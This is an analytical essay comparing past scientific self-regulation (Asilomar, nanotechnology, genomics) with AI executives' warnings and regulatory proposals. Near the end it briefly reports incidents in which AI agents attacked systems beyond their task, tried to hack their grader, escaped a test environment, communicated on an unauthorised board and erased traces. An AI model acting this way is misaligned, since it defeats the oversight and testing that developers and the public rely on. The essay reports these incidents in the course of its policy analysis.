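NIH soon judged its own rules too strict and relaxed them at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the physical requirements for some experiments with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. That year David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, and Allan Campbell, who had attended it, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee refused and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

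By 1991 none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. Fredrickson argues that this should not count in judging the conference, because the participants could not have known it, and the summary statement allowed that many of the risks might prove smaller than expected. The precautions probably don't explain the good record, since most work with the standard strain continued after NIH exempted it and still caused no epidemic.

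#### Two readings of the same events

On the favourable reading, scientists saw a possible danger, stopped their own work and started again carefully. In an interview for Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke at the conference, remembers people queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues about exciting results. Pausing was a real sacrifice for people that eager. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible.

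Critics think the biologists kept control over how the risk was defined. If the problem is that a microbe may escape, microbiologists decide what counts as a risk, and everyone else can only comment. Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) was an early argument that this narrow definition served researchers. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a 2015 essay on Asilomar's legacy, argued that scientists have since remembered the conference as proof that science should identify the problems and law should follow.

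Susan Wright takes the argument furthest in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*. Wright argues that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the issue by exerting their interests, and that nobody had resolved the technical problems. The best support for this is Wright's comparison with Britain. The microbes were the same in both countries throughout, but British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. The British advisory committee included trade unionists representing laboratory workers. After that, worries about foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged.

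These readings are partly compatible. The scientists could have been sincerely worried in 1974, frightened of Congress in 1977 and right about *E. coli* throughout. A wish to keep control is also an unlikely reason for publishing the letter, because the letter got Congress, the courts and the city of Cambridge involved in their laboratory work. But the critics are right that the scientists defined the problem. When NIH added 14 members to its committee in December 1978, including six non-biologists, the committee had already been working from the Asilomar framework for nearly four years. Jasanoff and colleagues doubt that the public members changed much.

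Some of this criticism had become common by February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that gathering the experts had been appropriate in 1975, when very few people did such work, but that researchers alone should no longer decide. The organisers invited social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities. The meeting covered too many subjects for participants to agree on one statement, so they produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of them. One condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out. Inf'OGM (2025), a French outlet critical of genetic modification, objected that private companies were now everywhere in the field. Cobb, who attended, concluded that people should argue about a technology before it is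 commercialised.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. Some could build copies of themselves.

Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, or 36 doublings. If the raw materials lasted, the machines would outweigh the Earth in under two days. He called the worst outcome, in which replicators convert living things into more replicators, "gray goo". He proposed that cooperating democracies develop the technology first, in sealed laboratories, and use it to build defences. His warning was therefore also a reason to hurry, much as Szilard's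 fear of a Nazi bomb had been.

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared the power to self-replicate, so a single mistake or malicious person could do unlimited damage. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research. Joy was an insider in computing but an outsider in chemistry. Journalists still paid attention, partly because a technology executive was calling for limits on technology.

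Both writers said little about the particles that companies were already making. Carbon nanotubes and metal oxide nanoparticles cannot copy themselves, but workers can breathe them in. People worried about machines predicted for the 2020s may not ask about the dust already in factories. This may be a case of crowding out, but it is hard to show that more people would have studied the dust if Drexler had never written.

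By the time Joy's essay appeared, chemists and physicists had a large programme to protect. In January 2000 President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed to spend nearly $500 million on it in its first year. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who had campaigned for the programme, began to argue in public that assemblers were impossible. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler's fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site. They would also be too sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

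Drexler replied that assemblers would not need fingers of that kind. Ribosomes in cells build proteins from instructions, which shows that molecular machines can assemble complicated things. In the final round, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler thought assemblers could position reactive molecules mechanically, as factory machines position parts. Neither could point to a decisive experiment. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of frightening the public: "You and people around you have scared our children."

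That same month President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for a field whose leaders rejected Drexler's warning. The Act required a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. That phrase is distinctive, and Drexler probably influenced the drafters, directly or indirectly. But the Act also required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, a process that chemists already used and that is not what Drexler meant by an assembler.

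In Britain, newspapers reported in April 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and in June the government commissioned a report from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004) found no evidence that anyone would make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and put the subject in an annex. The report concentrated instead on toxicity. Its panel recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, that factories and laboratories handle such particles as hazardous, and that companies list them on consumer product labels. The European Union later required cosmetics makers to identify nanomaterials in ingredient lists.

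Drexler also softened his earlier warnings. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators and that nobody was likely to make one by accident. Drexler told reporters he regretted the phrase "grey goo".

Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler. This doesn't refute Drexler's forecast, because he gave no firm date, but two decades after the 2003 law the machines were no closer to being a threat than before it. There was more evidence for the less dramatic danger, that nanomaterials might be toxic. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected mice with long carbon nanotubes and found inflammation like that caused by asbestos.

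This case counts against the idea that a warning reliably gives its author authority. Drexler's story did make the technology seem extraordinarily powerful, and politicians were still using that picture when they voted for the money. The researchers who received the money had every reason to keep the power and drop the monster. Smalley had a commercial interest too, having co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, so the argument with Drexler was never a purely scientific one. (None of this bears on whether fingers made of atoms are too fat.)

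### Genomics

The Human Genome Project, which formally began in 1990, aimed to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first director at NIH, warned of its dangers. He had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and then called at Asilomar for an end to the pause. In 1988 he announced that part of the new project's budget would pay for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The share was about 3% at first and later 5%, and in 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5%.

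This time the dangers were social. Employers or insurers might reject people because of their genes, laboratories might sell tests that nobody could interpret, and governments might revive eugenics, the attempt to breed better humans. Watson admitted that one reason to start an ethics programme quickly was that failing to do so might be "falsely used as evidence that I was a closet eugenicist". Jasanoff and colleagues call the programme a defensive move by big biology to show that it deserved public money.

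ELSI researchers could study almost any consequence of the genome project, but the programme left out the question of whether to have the project and had no power to stop or slow the sequencing. Jasanoff and colleagues complain more generally that biomedical researchers treat the price of treatments, and who gets them, as someone else's responsibility. They note that some Americans still could not afford insulin thirty-five years after Genentech made it with recombinant DNA.

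Governments responded slowly, with fairly specific measures. An ELSI working group recommended in 1993 that health insurers should not use genetic information to deny coverage. Members of Congress introduced bills along these lines from 1995, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law in 2008. It restrains employers and health insurers but does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance. The programme presumably helped by giving legislators experts to consult and a problem that had already been analysed. But the law took thirteen years of bargaining and passed almost unanimously, so many other causes may have contributed.

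Some employers did misuse genetic testing, but researchers have found few documented cases. In the best-known case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a genetic trait. The federal employment commission sued in 2001, and the company settled for $2.2 million. The small number of cases could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the law deterred employers, or that people rarely find out why they did not get a job.

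The genome project's promises fared worse than its warnings. In June 2000 Clinton said that the genome would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Philip Abelson, a former editor of *Science* who still wrote editorials for it, predicted that the world would ultimately get most of its food, fuel and fibre from genetically altered plants (Ars Electronica, 1999). Francis Collins, Watson's successor, described in 1999 how a doctor in 2010 might use a patient's genes to plan prevention and choose drugs. In 2010 Collins wrote in *Nature* that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest.

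*The Drugs Don't Work* (2003), by Adam Hedgecoe and Paul Martin, examines the promise of pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect people's responses to medicines. The field had existed since the 1950s without attracting much money. In the late 1990s its supporters offered a vision of prescriptions fitted to each patient, and companies, funders and regulators began to organise around it before many such treatments existed. This is another example of the promise-requirement cycle.

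In *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004), Paul Nightingale and Martin compared the rise in research spending on medical biotechnology with several measures of output and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, and that policymakers who planned for a revolution were relying on wildly optimistic expectations. Their evidence ends in 2004, and some of the promises have since come true, though later than predicted. Britain approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, in 2023. A government that had planned its health budget around those promises coming true by 2010 would still have been wrong by more than a decade.

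There is also some evidence that ethical debate made the promises more credible. In a 2010 article on bioethics and expectations, Hedgecoe argued that bioethicists had this effect when they debated the problems of personalised prescribing, because they tended to accept that it was coming. For example, asking who should see a patient's drug-response profile assumes that patients will have one. This fits the earlier suggestion that a warning can make a technology seem more powerful, but the evidence comes from what bioethicists wrote and does not measure what people believed as a result.

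### How far the cases apply to AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Researchers doing the experiments | Drexler, an engineer and author; Joy, a computer executive | Watson, director of the project |
| Danger named | Escape of new infectious microbes | Runaway self-replicating machines | Discrimination, misuse of tests, eugenics |
| Left out | Weapons, ethics, crop release, public say | Toxicity of existing particles | Whether to proceed |
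| What governments did | NIH adopted the scientists' rules; Congress passed nothing | US funded the field and ordered a study; UK and EU turned to particles | US funded ethics research and, in 2008, restricted discrimination |
| How the forecast fared | No harm appeared; NIH relaxed the rules | No such machine exists; particle risks gained support | Some discrimination; medical promises ran late |
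| Commercial stake when warning | Small; a patent application followed within months | Drexler's books; Joy's firm was in computing | Public budget; Watson also held biotechnology shares |

AI executives sometimes cite Asilomar as a precedent, but the comparison needs care, mainly because the commercial stakes were different. Most signers of the 1974 letter were university scientists living on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. But Cobb writes that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on the basic method. Had this come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Merck, General Electric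 and the drug company Searle had people at the conference. Science for the People was already drawing attention to the patents in *Dealing With Experts*, its account of the controversy.

People trusted the 1974 letter partly because its signers appeared to have no financial interest. A patent application that few people knew about could have discredited the biologists, and an executive whose company already sells the technology has a much larger credibility problem. The trust placed in the letter therefore does not carry over to warnings from company heads, although those warnings may still be right.

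Enforcement also differed. NIH could withhold grants from almost everyone doing the research, so it could enforce its guidelines without a new law. The companies that build frontier AI raise their own money, so no grant-giving agency can make them comply in the same way. They more closely resemble the private laboratories of 1977, which the guidelines did not bind and which Congress tried and failed to regulate by statute.

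Biological containment also depended on tests that scientists could run. They could weaken a strain of *E. coli*, count how many bacteria survived and feed the strain to animals. The four laboratory safety levels drew on decades of work with known diseases. Anyone who proposes similar levels for AI models has to say what to measure in place of bacterial survival, and whether a barrier designed for a laboratory still works once the public is using the product.

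Finally, these three cases are famous partly because people listened. Nobody has compiled a list of researchers' warnings that officials ignored, so we can learn very little from them about how often such warnings get attention.

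## What AI executives have said about danger and containment

The people who give the best-known warnings about AI run companies that sell it, unlike the biologists of 1974, and the policies they propose have changed since 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licences, then for light rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially asked for disclosure and later for slower development.

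### Suleyman's argument for containment

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In the book, he fears that AI and synthetic biology will give many people great power at low cost, so that a small group could start a pandemic or disable a country's infrastructure. He expects that within a few years an AI will be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website with little human help, but he gives no date for a catastrophe.

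He defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its life. This is much broader than the air locks and weakened bacteria of Asilomar, since it includes laws, treaties and professional habits. He thinks containment looks impossible for two reasons. First, useful technologies have nearly always spread, even where rulers tried to stop them, and he counts nuclear weapons as only a partial exception. Second, the motives for building AI are independent of one another, so if companies stopped caring about profit, rivalry between states, scientists' wish to publish and ego would remain.

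Suleyman argues that containment is necessary all the same, because the alternatives are worse. Without it, societies face either a catastrophe or the kind of total surveillance that could prevent one. Giving up new technology altogether would lead to stagnation and decline. This is a good argument for trying, but it does not show that containment can work, because something can be both necessary and impossible. The case for feasibility rests on his ten steps:

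1. research on technical safety, with perhaps a fifth of leading companies' research budgets reserved for it
2. audits by outsiders
3. use of choke points, such as the few firms that make advanced chips, to buy time
4. critics who help to build the technology
5. companies with a legal purpose beyond profit
6. governments that employ their own experts, license developers and reform taxes
7. treaties
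8. a culture of admitting failures
9. popular movements
10. coherence, meaning that all of these work together

The fourth of Suleyman's ten steps treats building AI as a responsible way to respond to worries about it, which gives him a role in his own plan. The list is long enough that almost any AI law will resemble one of the steps, so a resemblance is very weak evidence that legislators got the idea from his book.

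### Altman's two appearances in the Senate

Altman was less systematic when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives and added "We are too", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He discussed harms ranging from election disinformation and lost jobs to an unspecified "significant harm to the world", and did not forecast when the worst might occur.

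In his written statement, Altman asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. In the hearing, he went further and proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Senator John Kennedy asked if he would be willing to run the agency, Altman, who was offering to advise on rules he would then have to follow, replied that he loved his current job.

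Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told senators in 2016 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that works at human level in many fields, was 10 to 100 years away. He wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He also wrote that AGI would "create new risk areas", but he gave more space to the danger that an authoritarian version of AI might prevail over an American one. His remedy for that danger was chips, energy and data centres, including the $500 billion Stargate project that OpenAI had announced with Oracle and SoftBank. He did not propose licensing in the written statement.

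In the spoken session Altman was blunter. When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) opens with a summary in which Altman calls it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. In a machine transcript from Coconote, the question was slightly narrower, asking how harmful it would be to copy the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman's reversal on licensing seems real, because a licence is a form of prior approval and he did not mention the lighter kind he had once wanted. Still, the question was leading, and someone who favoured light licensing could have given the same answer.

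By 2025, his forecast was nearer and more definite, but his remedy was weaker. The two are consistent only because he had also changed the main danger from the technology going wrong to a rival winning. In both years, his request matched what lawmakers already wanted. Fortune described the lawmakers of 2025 as largely friendly and deferential, and Ted Cruz, the chairman, opened the hearing by attacking audits and risk assessments. Given that match, the "rule of anticipated reactions" implies that he would have looked influential whether or not he was.

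### Amodei's testimony of July 2023

Amodei's first major appearance in the Senate came ten weeks after Altman's, before the same subcommittee. He concentrated on the danger that AI could help people misuse biology. Anthropic had studied this with biosecurity experts for six months, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and had found early signs of trouble. Amodei said that AI could not yet supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack, but that there was a substantial risk it would within two to three years. He placed a threat to humanity's existence further off. In remarks quoted by Fox News, he told the senators that officials Anthropic had briefed "found the results disquieting" and that "private action is not enough".

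He asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, chiefly by limiting exports of the equipment used to build AI, to test the most powerful models, and to fund the development of those tests, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, and insisted that they pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before companies could release them.

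In June 2026, almost three years after this forecast, Amodei was still writing that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. He had predicted a risk, not an attack, so the delay does not prove him wrong, but an official who treated "two to three years" as a deadline would have expected the danger too early.

### From disclosure to a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of 19,000 words by Semafor's count. It asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million AI workers, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and much faster than a person. He thought such AI might be one to two years away, though possibly much further. He warned that it could act on its own goals, help terrorists, help a dictator or company seize power, cause mass unemployment, or change society so rapidly that it becomes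 unstable in ways nobody foresees. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he included his own industry among the risks, calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they own the data centres, train the models and have daily contact with millions of users.

In this essay, Amodei gave companies most of the responsibility for addressing the danger of AI acting on its own goals. He said they must train models to have good values, look inside them for signs of deception, and both monitor their behavior in use and publish what goes wrong. He listed legislation fourth and wanted it to begin with transparency, by requiring frontier model developers to disclose their safety practices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic supported, already did this.

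He gave several reasons for stopping there. Nobody knew for certain that the risks would be serious. Regulation imposes costs on people who doubt the risks, and "there is some chance they are right". Badly designed tests could waste time without making anyone safer, and the resulting backlash would make later laws harder to pass. He added that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" would justify stronger rules.

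Five months later he decided that this evidence had arrived. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Transparency was no longer enough, and he now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US:

- outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power
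- they would test for help with hacking, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three
- the government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds
- companies would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it, so Amodei had become a sponsor of a bill as well as a witness to the danger. (He wanted the opposite for medicine, where he feared that slow regulators would hold up the drugs AI discovers.)

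Amodei had at least stated beforehand what would change his mind, which most people do not do. But the condition was loose, and he judged for himself when it had been met, based on a model his own company had built. He also gives two explanations for his earlier caution: that transparency was "the right approach at that time" because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that measures like it were never enough but "felt like all that was possible". The first is about evidence and the second about politics, and an official deciding how far to trust the next request would want to know which mattered more.

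The essays also make the change look more like a steady escalation than it was. Amodei had already asked in July 2023 for outsiders to test AI systems before release, with aeroplanes as the model. He then moved to transparency and later returned to testing, with more detail and an explicit power to block releases. Along the way, he says, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because rules written too early can miss the real dangers.

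In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

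That forecast describes a specific event between March and September 2027, so people will be able to check whether it happens. If it does not, Amodei could say that the precautions worked, which is a common problem with warnings meant to prevent what they predict.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could examine training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's own safety documents ran to hundreds of pages,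 "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Calls for outside testing continued. On the day the essay was published, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access, 16 months after his "disastrous" remark. The phrase did not originate with Amodei, since employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by late July, when Reece (2026) linked to it. If a future law uses the term "pacing", those employees could therefore have influenced its wording as much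 as Amodei did.

Amodei also explains why he did not support the pause that others proposed in 2023. He argues that nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently or deceive anyone very much, so studying their alignment (whether their goals match what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This argument is persuasive for laboratory research but less so for public deliberation, the other use he proposes for the extra time. Legislatures and voters did not need a more capable model to start deliberating, and Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a serious danger might be two to three years away.

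In November, Amodei turned the programme into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

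### Barkett's comparison of two hopeful essays

Barkett studied how such texts persuade in two earlier and much more cheerful essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Barkett chose them because they are the same kind of document, appeared within weeks of each other and came from competitors with different attitudes to risk. Altman's is about a tenth as long and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's is full of qualifications and numbers. Barkett reasons that if rivals who want to look different still argue in the same way, the cause is probably partly the position they share. Through close reading, Barkett finds four persuasive moves in both essays.

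Self-exemption means rejecting the role of prophet and then taking it on. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets "leading their people to salvation", then predicts doubled lifespans and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Altman's disclaimer is a single sentence conceding that the story will not be entirely positive.

The next rhetorical move, which Barkett calls teleological naturalization, is to present AI as the next stage of history rather than something particular firms chose to build. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked".

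Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a risk without changing one's conclusion. Altman, for example, mentions job losses and then says that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.

The last move, implicit indispensability, makes the firm seem essential without describing it as a business. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, or names anyone else who might do the job. Both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the company.

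Barkett's study does not measure how readers received the essays, and Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. Genre may also explain part of it, since both texts are hopeful essays about the future, and a professor with no company might make most of the same moves. Barkett notes that no directly comparable firm exists to serve as a counterexample. Essays by people who do not run firms would be a useful substitute, since they would show how much of the similarity comes from running a firm and how much from the genre.

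### The same test on a warning

Barkett's four moves come from promises, but they may also appear in warnings such as Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the opening, Amodei sets out how he thinks people should discuss danger. He compares humanity to an adolescent facing a test of maturity, rejects "doomerism", admits that he may be wrong and asks for government action that is as limited as possible.

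Amodei appeals to history when he calls the present a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". His comparison to adolescence also suggests inevitability, since nobody can decline to enter it. He writes that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", but the sentence does not identify who will hand over that power, and his company is one of the few candidates.

Amodei exempts himself only in part. He criticises people who think about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and soon afterwards describes a machine nation that might take over the world. But Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by whether an admission of uncertainty narrows what follows. Amodei's admission narrows his remedy a good deal, since uncertainty is his reason for asking only for limited rules, though it hardly narrows the range of disasters he describes.

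In this essay, Amodei treats risk in nearly the opposite way from the one Barkett found. Danger is the main subject, and he offers reassurance only briefly, when he says that he believes in "our ability to prevail". Indispensability is an even weaker theme. The "we" that must make a battle plan is as vague as in the earlier essay, but a few pages later he repeatedly names Anthropic, discusses the commercial race and lists AI companies among the dangers. He openly presents Anthropic as a business with a part to play.

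On this reading, one move carries over intact, one carries over in part and two change a great deal. This is only one passage, and another reader might score it differently, but it suggests that critics should not assume a warning works the same way as a promise. Later essays also bear on Barkett's claim that such visions leave out futures in which AI develops at another pace, under other rules or under other institutions. By September 2026 Amodei was proposing a different pace and different rules, but he had not proposed that anyone else should build the technology.

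### The remedies side by side

| Text | Main danger | Forecast | Remedy | Speaker's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave*, 2023 | Cheap power to do mass harm | Highly capable agents in a few years | Ten steps, from safety research to treaties | Builder who invites critics to build |
| Altman, May 2023 | Disinformation, job losses, wider harm | None | Licensing agency, standards, audits | Adviser and future licensee |
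| Amodei, July 2023 | Help with biological weapons | Two to three years | Chip controls, tests before release, funding for tests | Source of research on the danger |
| Altman, May 2025 | Authoritarian AI prevails | AGI by January 2029 | Data centres, energy, light rules | Builder of national infrastructure |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Five dangers, from rogue AI to social upheaval | Possibly one to two years | Transparency laws, chip controls | Developer that discloses its own failures |
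| Amodei, June 2026 | Hacking now, biology and loss of control soon | Powerful AI likely if trends hold another year or two | Outside tests, power to block release | Sponsor of a bill |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Swarms of agents beyond control | Six to 12 months | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits on pace | First company to comply |

Under every remedy in the table, the leading companies keep building AI. All the remedies except Altman's from 2025 involve some outside check on the most capable models, or at least more disclosure about them, and these checks depend heavily on knowledge the companies hold. Most of the speakers also want democracies, and usually the US, to stay ahead.

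Money and penalties get much less attention. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. Karpf argues that if they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and that if the industry's own funders match those salaries, the evaluators will not be independent. Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, and that regulators could hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The list of measures in Amodei's June essay omits liability, but it does include a government power to stop a release, so Karpf goes too far in concluding that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself.

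The public also has a small part in the executives' proposals. Amodei writes in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, but none of his three steps gives citizens a decision to make. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace instead. The assembly would represent humanity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Suleyman briefly suggested citizens' assemblies in 2023, under the ninth of his ten steps.

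## The view that insiders give warnings governments need

An engineer who reports a crack in a bridge may want the repair contract, but has also seen the crack. Some people think governments should listen to AI executives for the same reason. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a version of this case after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026. In full, the argument has four premises:

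1. Companies that build frontier AI see what it can do, and how it fails, before anyone else.
2. Governments do not have this knowledge and cannot easily get it.
3. A warning that invites regulation costs the speaker something, so few executives would give one for show.
4. Many of the people giving warnings held the same views before they had companies to protect.

If all four are true, an official who ignores the warnings is throwing away good information from people who had reasons to keep quiet.

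### What companies see first

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for the first two premises. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) reports that between May and July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to escape their testing environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to erase the traces. OpenAI was still training and testing these models, so no customer or official could have come across the problem by using ChatGPT. Two outside groups later investigated, but at OpenAI's discretion and only within the scope it allowed.

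Private data can also change the minds of well-informed outsiders. In the autumn Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, then revised its predictions. Its most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would probably happen in 2027. If full-time forecasters were that far behind, legislators presumably were too.

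But companies do not always see their own failures. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to the message board, and noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Executives also speak on subjects beyond what their companies know. Internal data can show how quickly a model is learning to hack, but not whether a licensing agency would work. A retired aviation regulator may know more about that than anyone at Anthropic.

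Carson wants mandatory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests, so that Congress doesn't have to take executives at their word. This seems to me the right conclusion from the first two premises, but it partly undermines the view that governments need insiders' warnings, because a government with those powers would depend much less on warnings from anyone.

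### What a warning costs

The third premise needs more support than the warnings themselves, because making a claim usually takes little effort, whether or not it is true. A used-car dealer can call any car reliable, but a dealer who adds a free five-year warranty will lose money if the cars are bad. The warranty is therefore much better evidence than the dealer's word. Economists call such a warranty a costly signal, which works only if it costs bluffers more than honest people. An expensive showroom costs every dealer the same, so it is not evidence that the cars are reliable.

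Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied the idea to AI. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) links to the center's work on credible signals, such as pledges that a government or company would suffer for breaking. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also considers fakeability, or how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

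By these standards, Altman's 2023 call for AI licensing was a weak signal. He had dropped it by 2025 without obvious consequences. Some critics think companies ask for rules that would hurt their rivals more, in which case asking involves no sacrifice.

There is some evidence that executives expect warnings to hurt their companies. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his talk of AI danger. According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Garrison Lovely recounts this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, his December 2024 survey in Obsolete of what technology executives had said about human extinction.

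Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm to state explicitly that AI could cause it. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos thought it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely asks why so few of the industry's richest members give such warnings if the warnings serve the industry.

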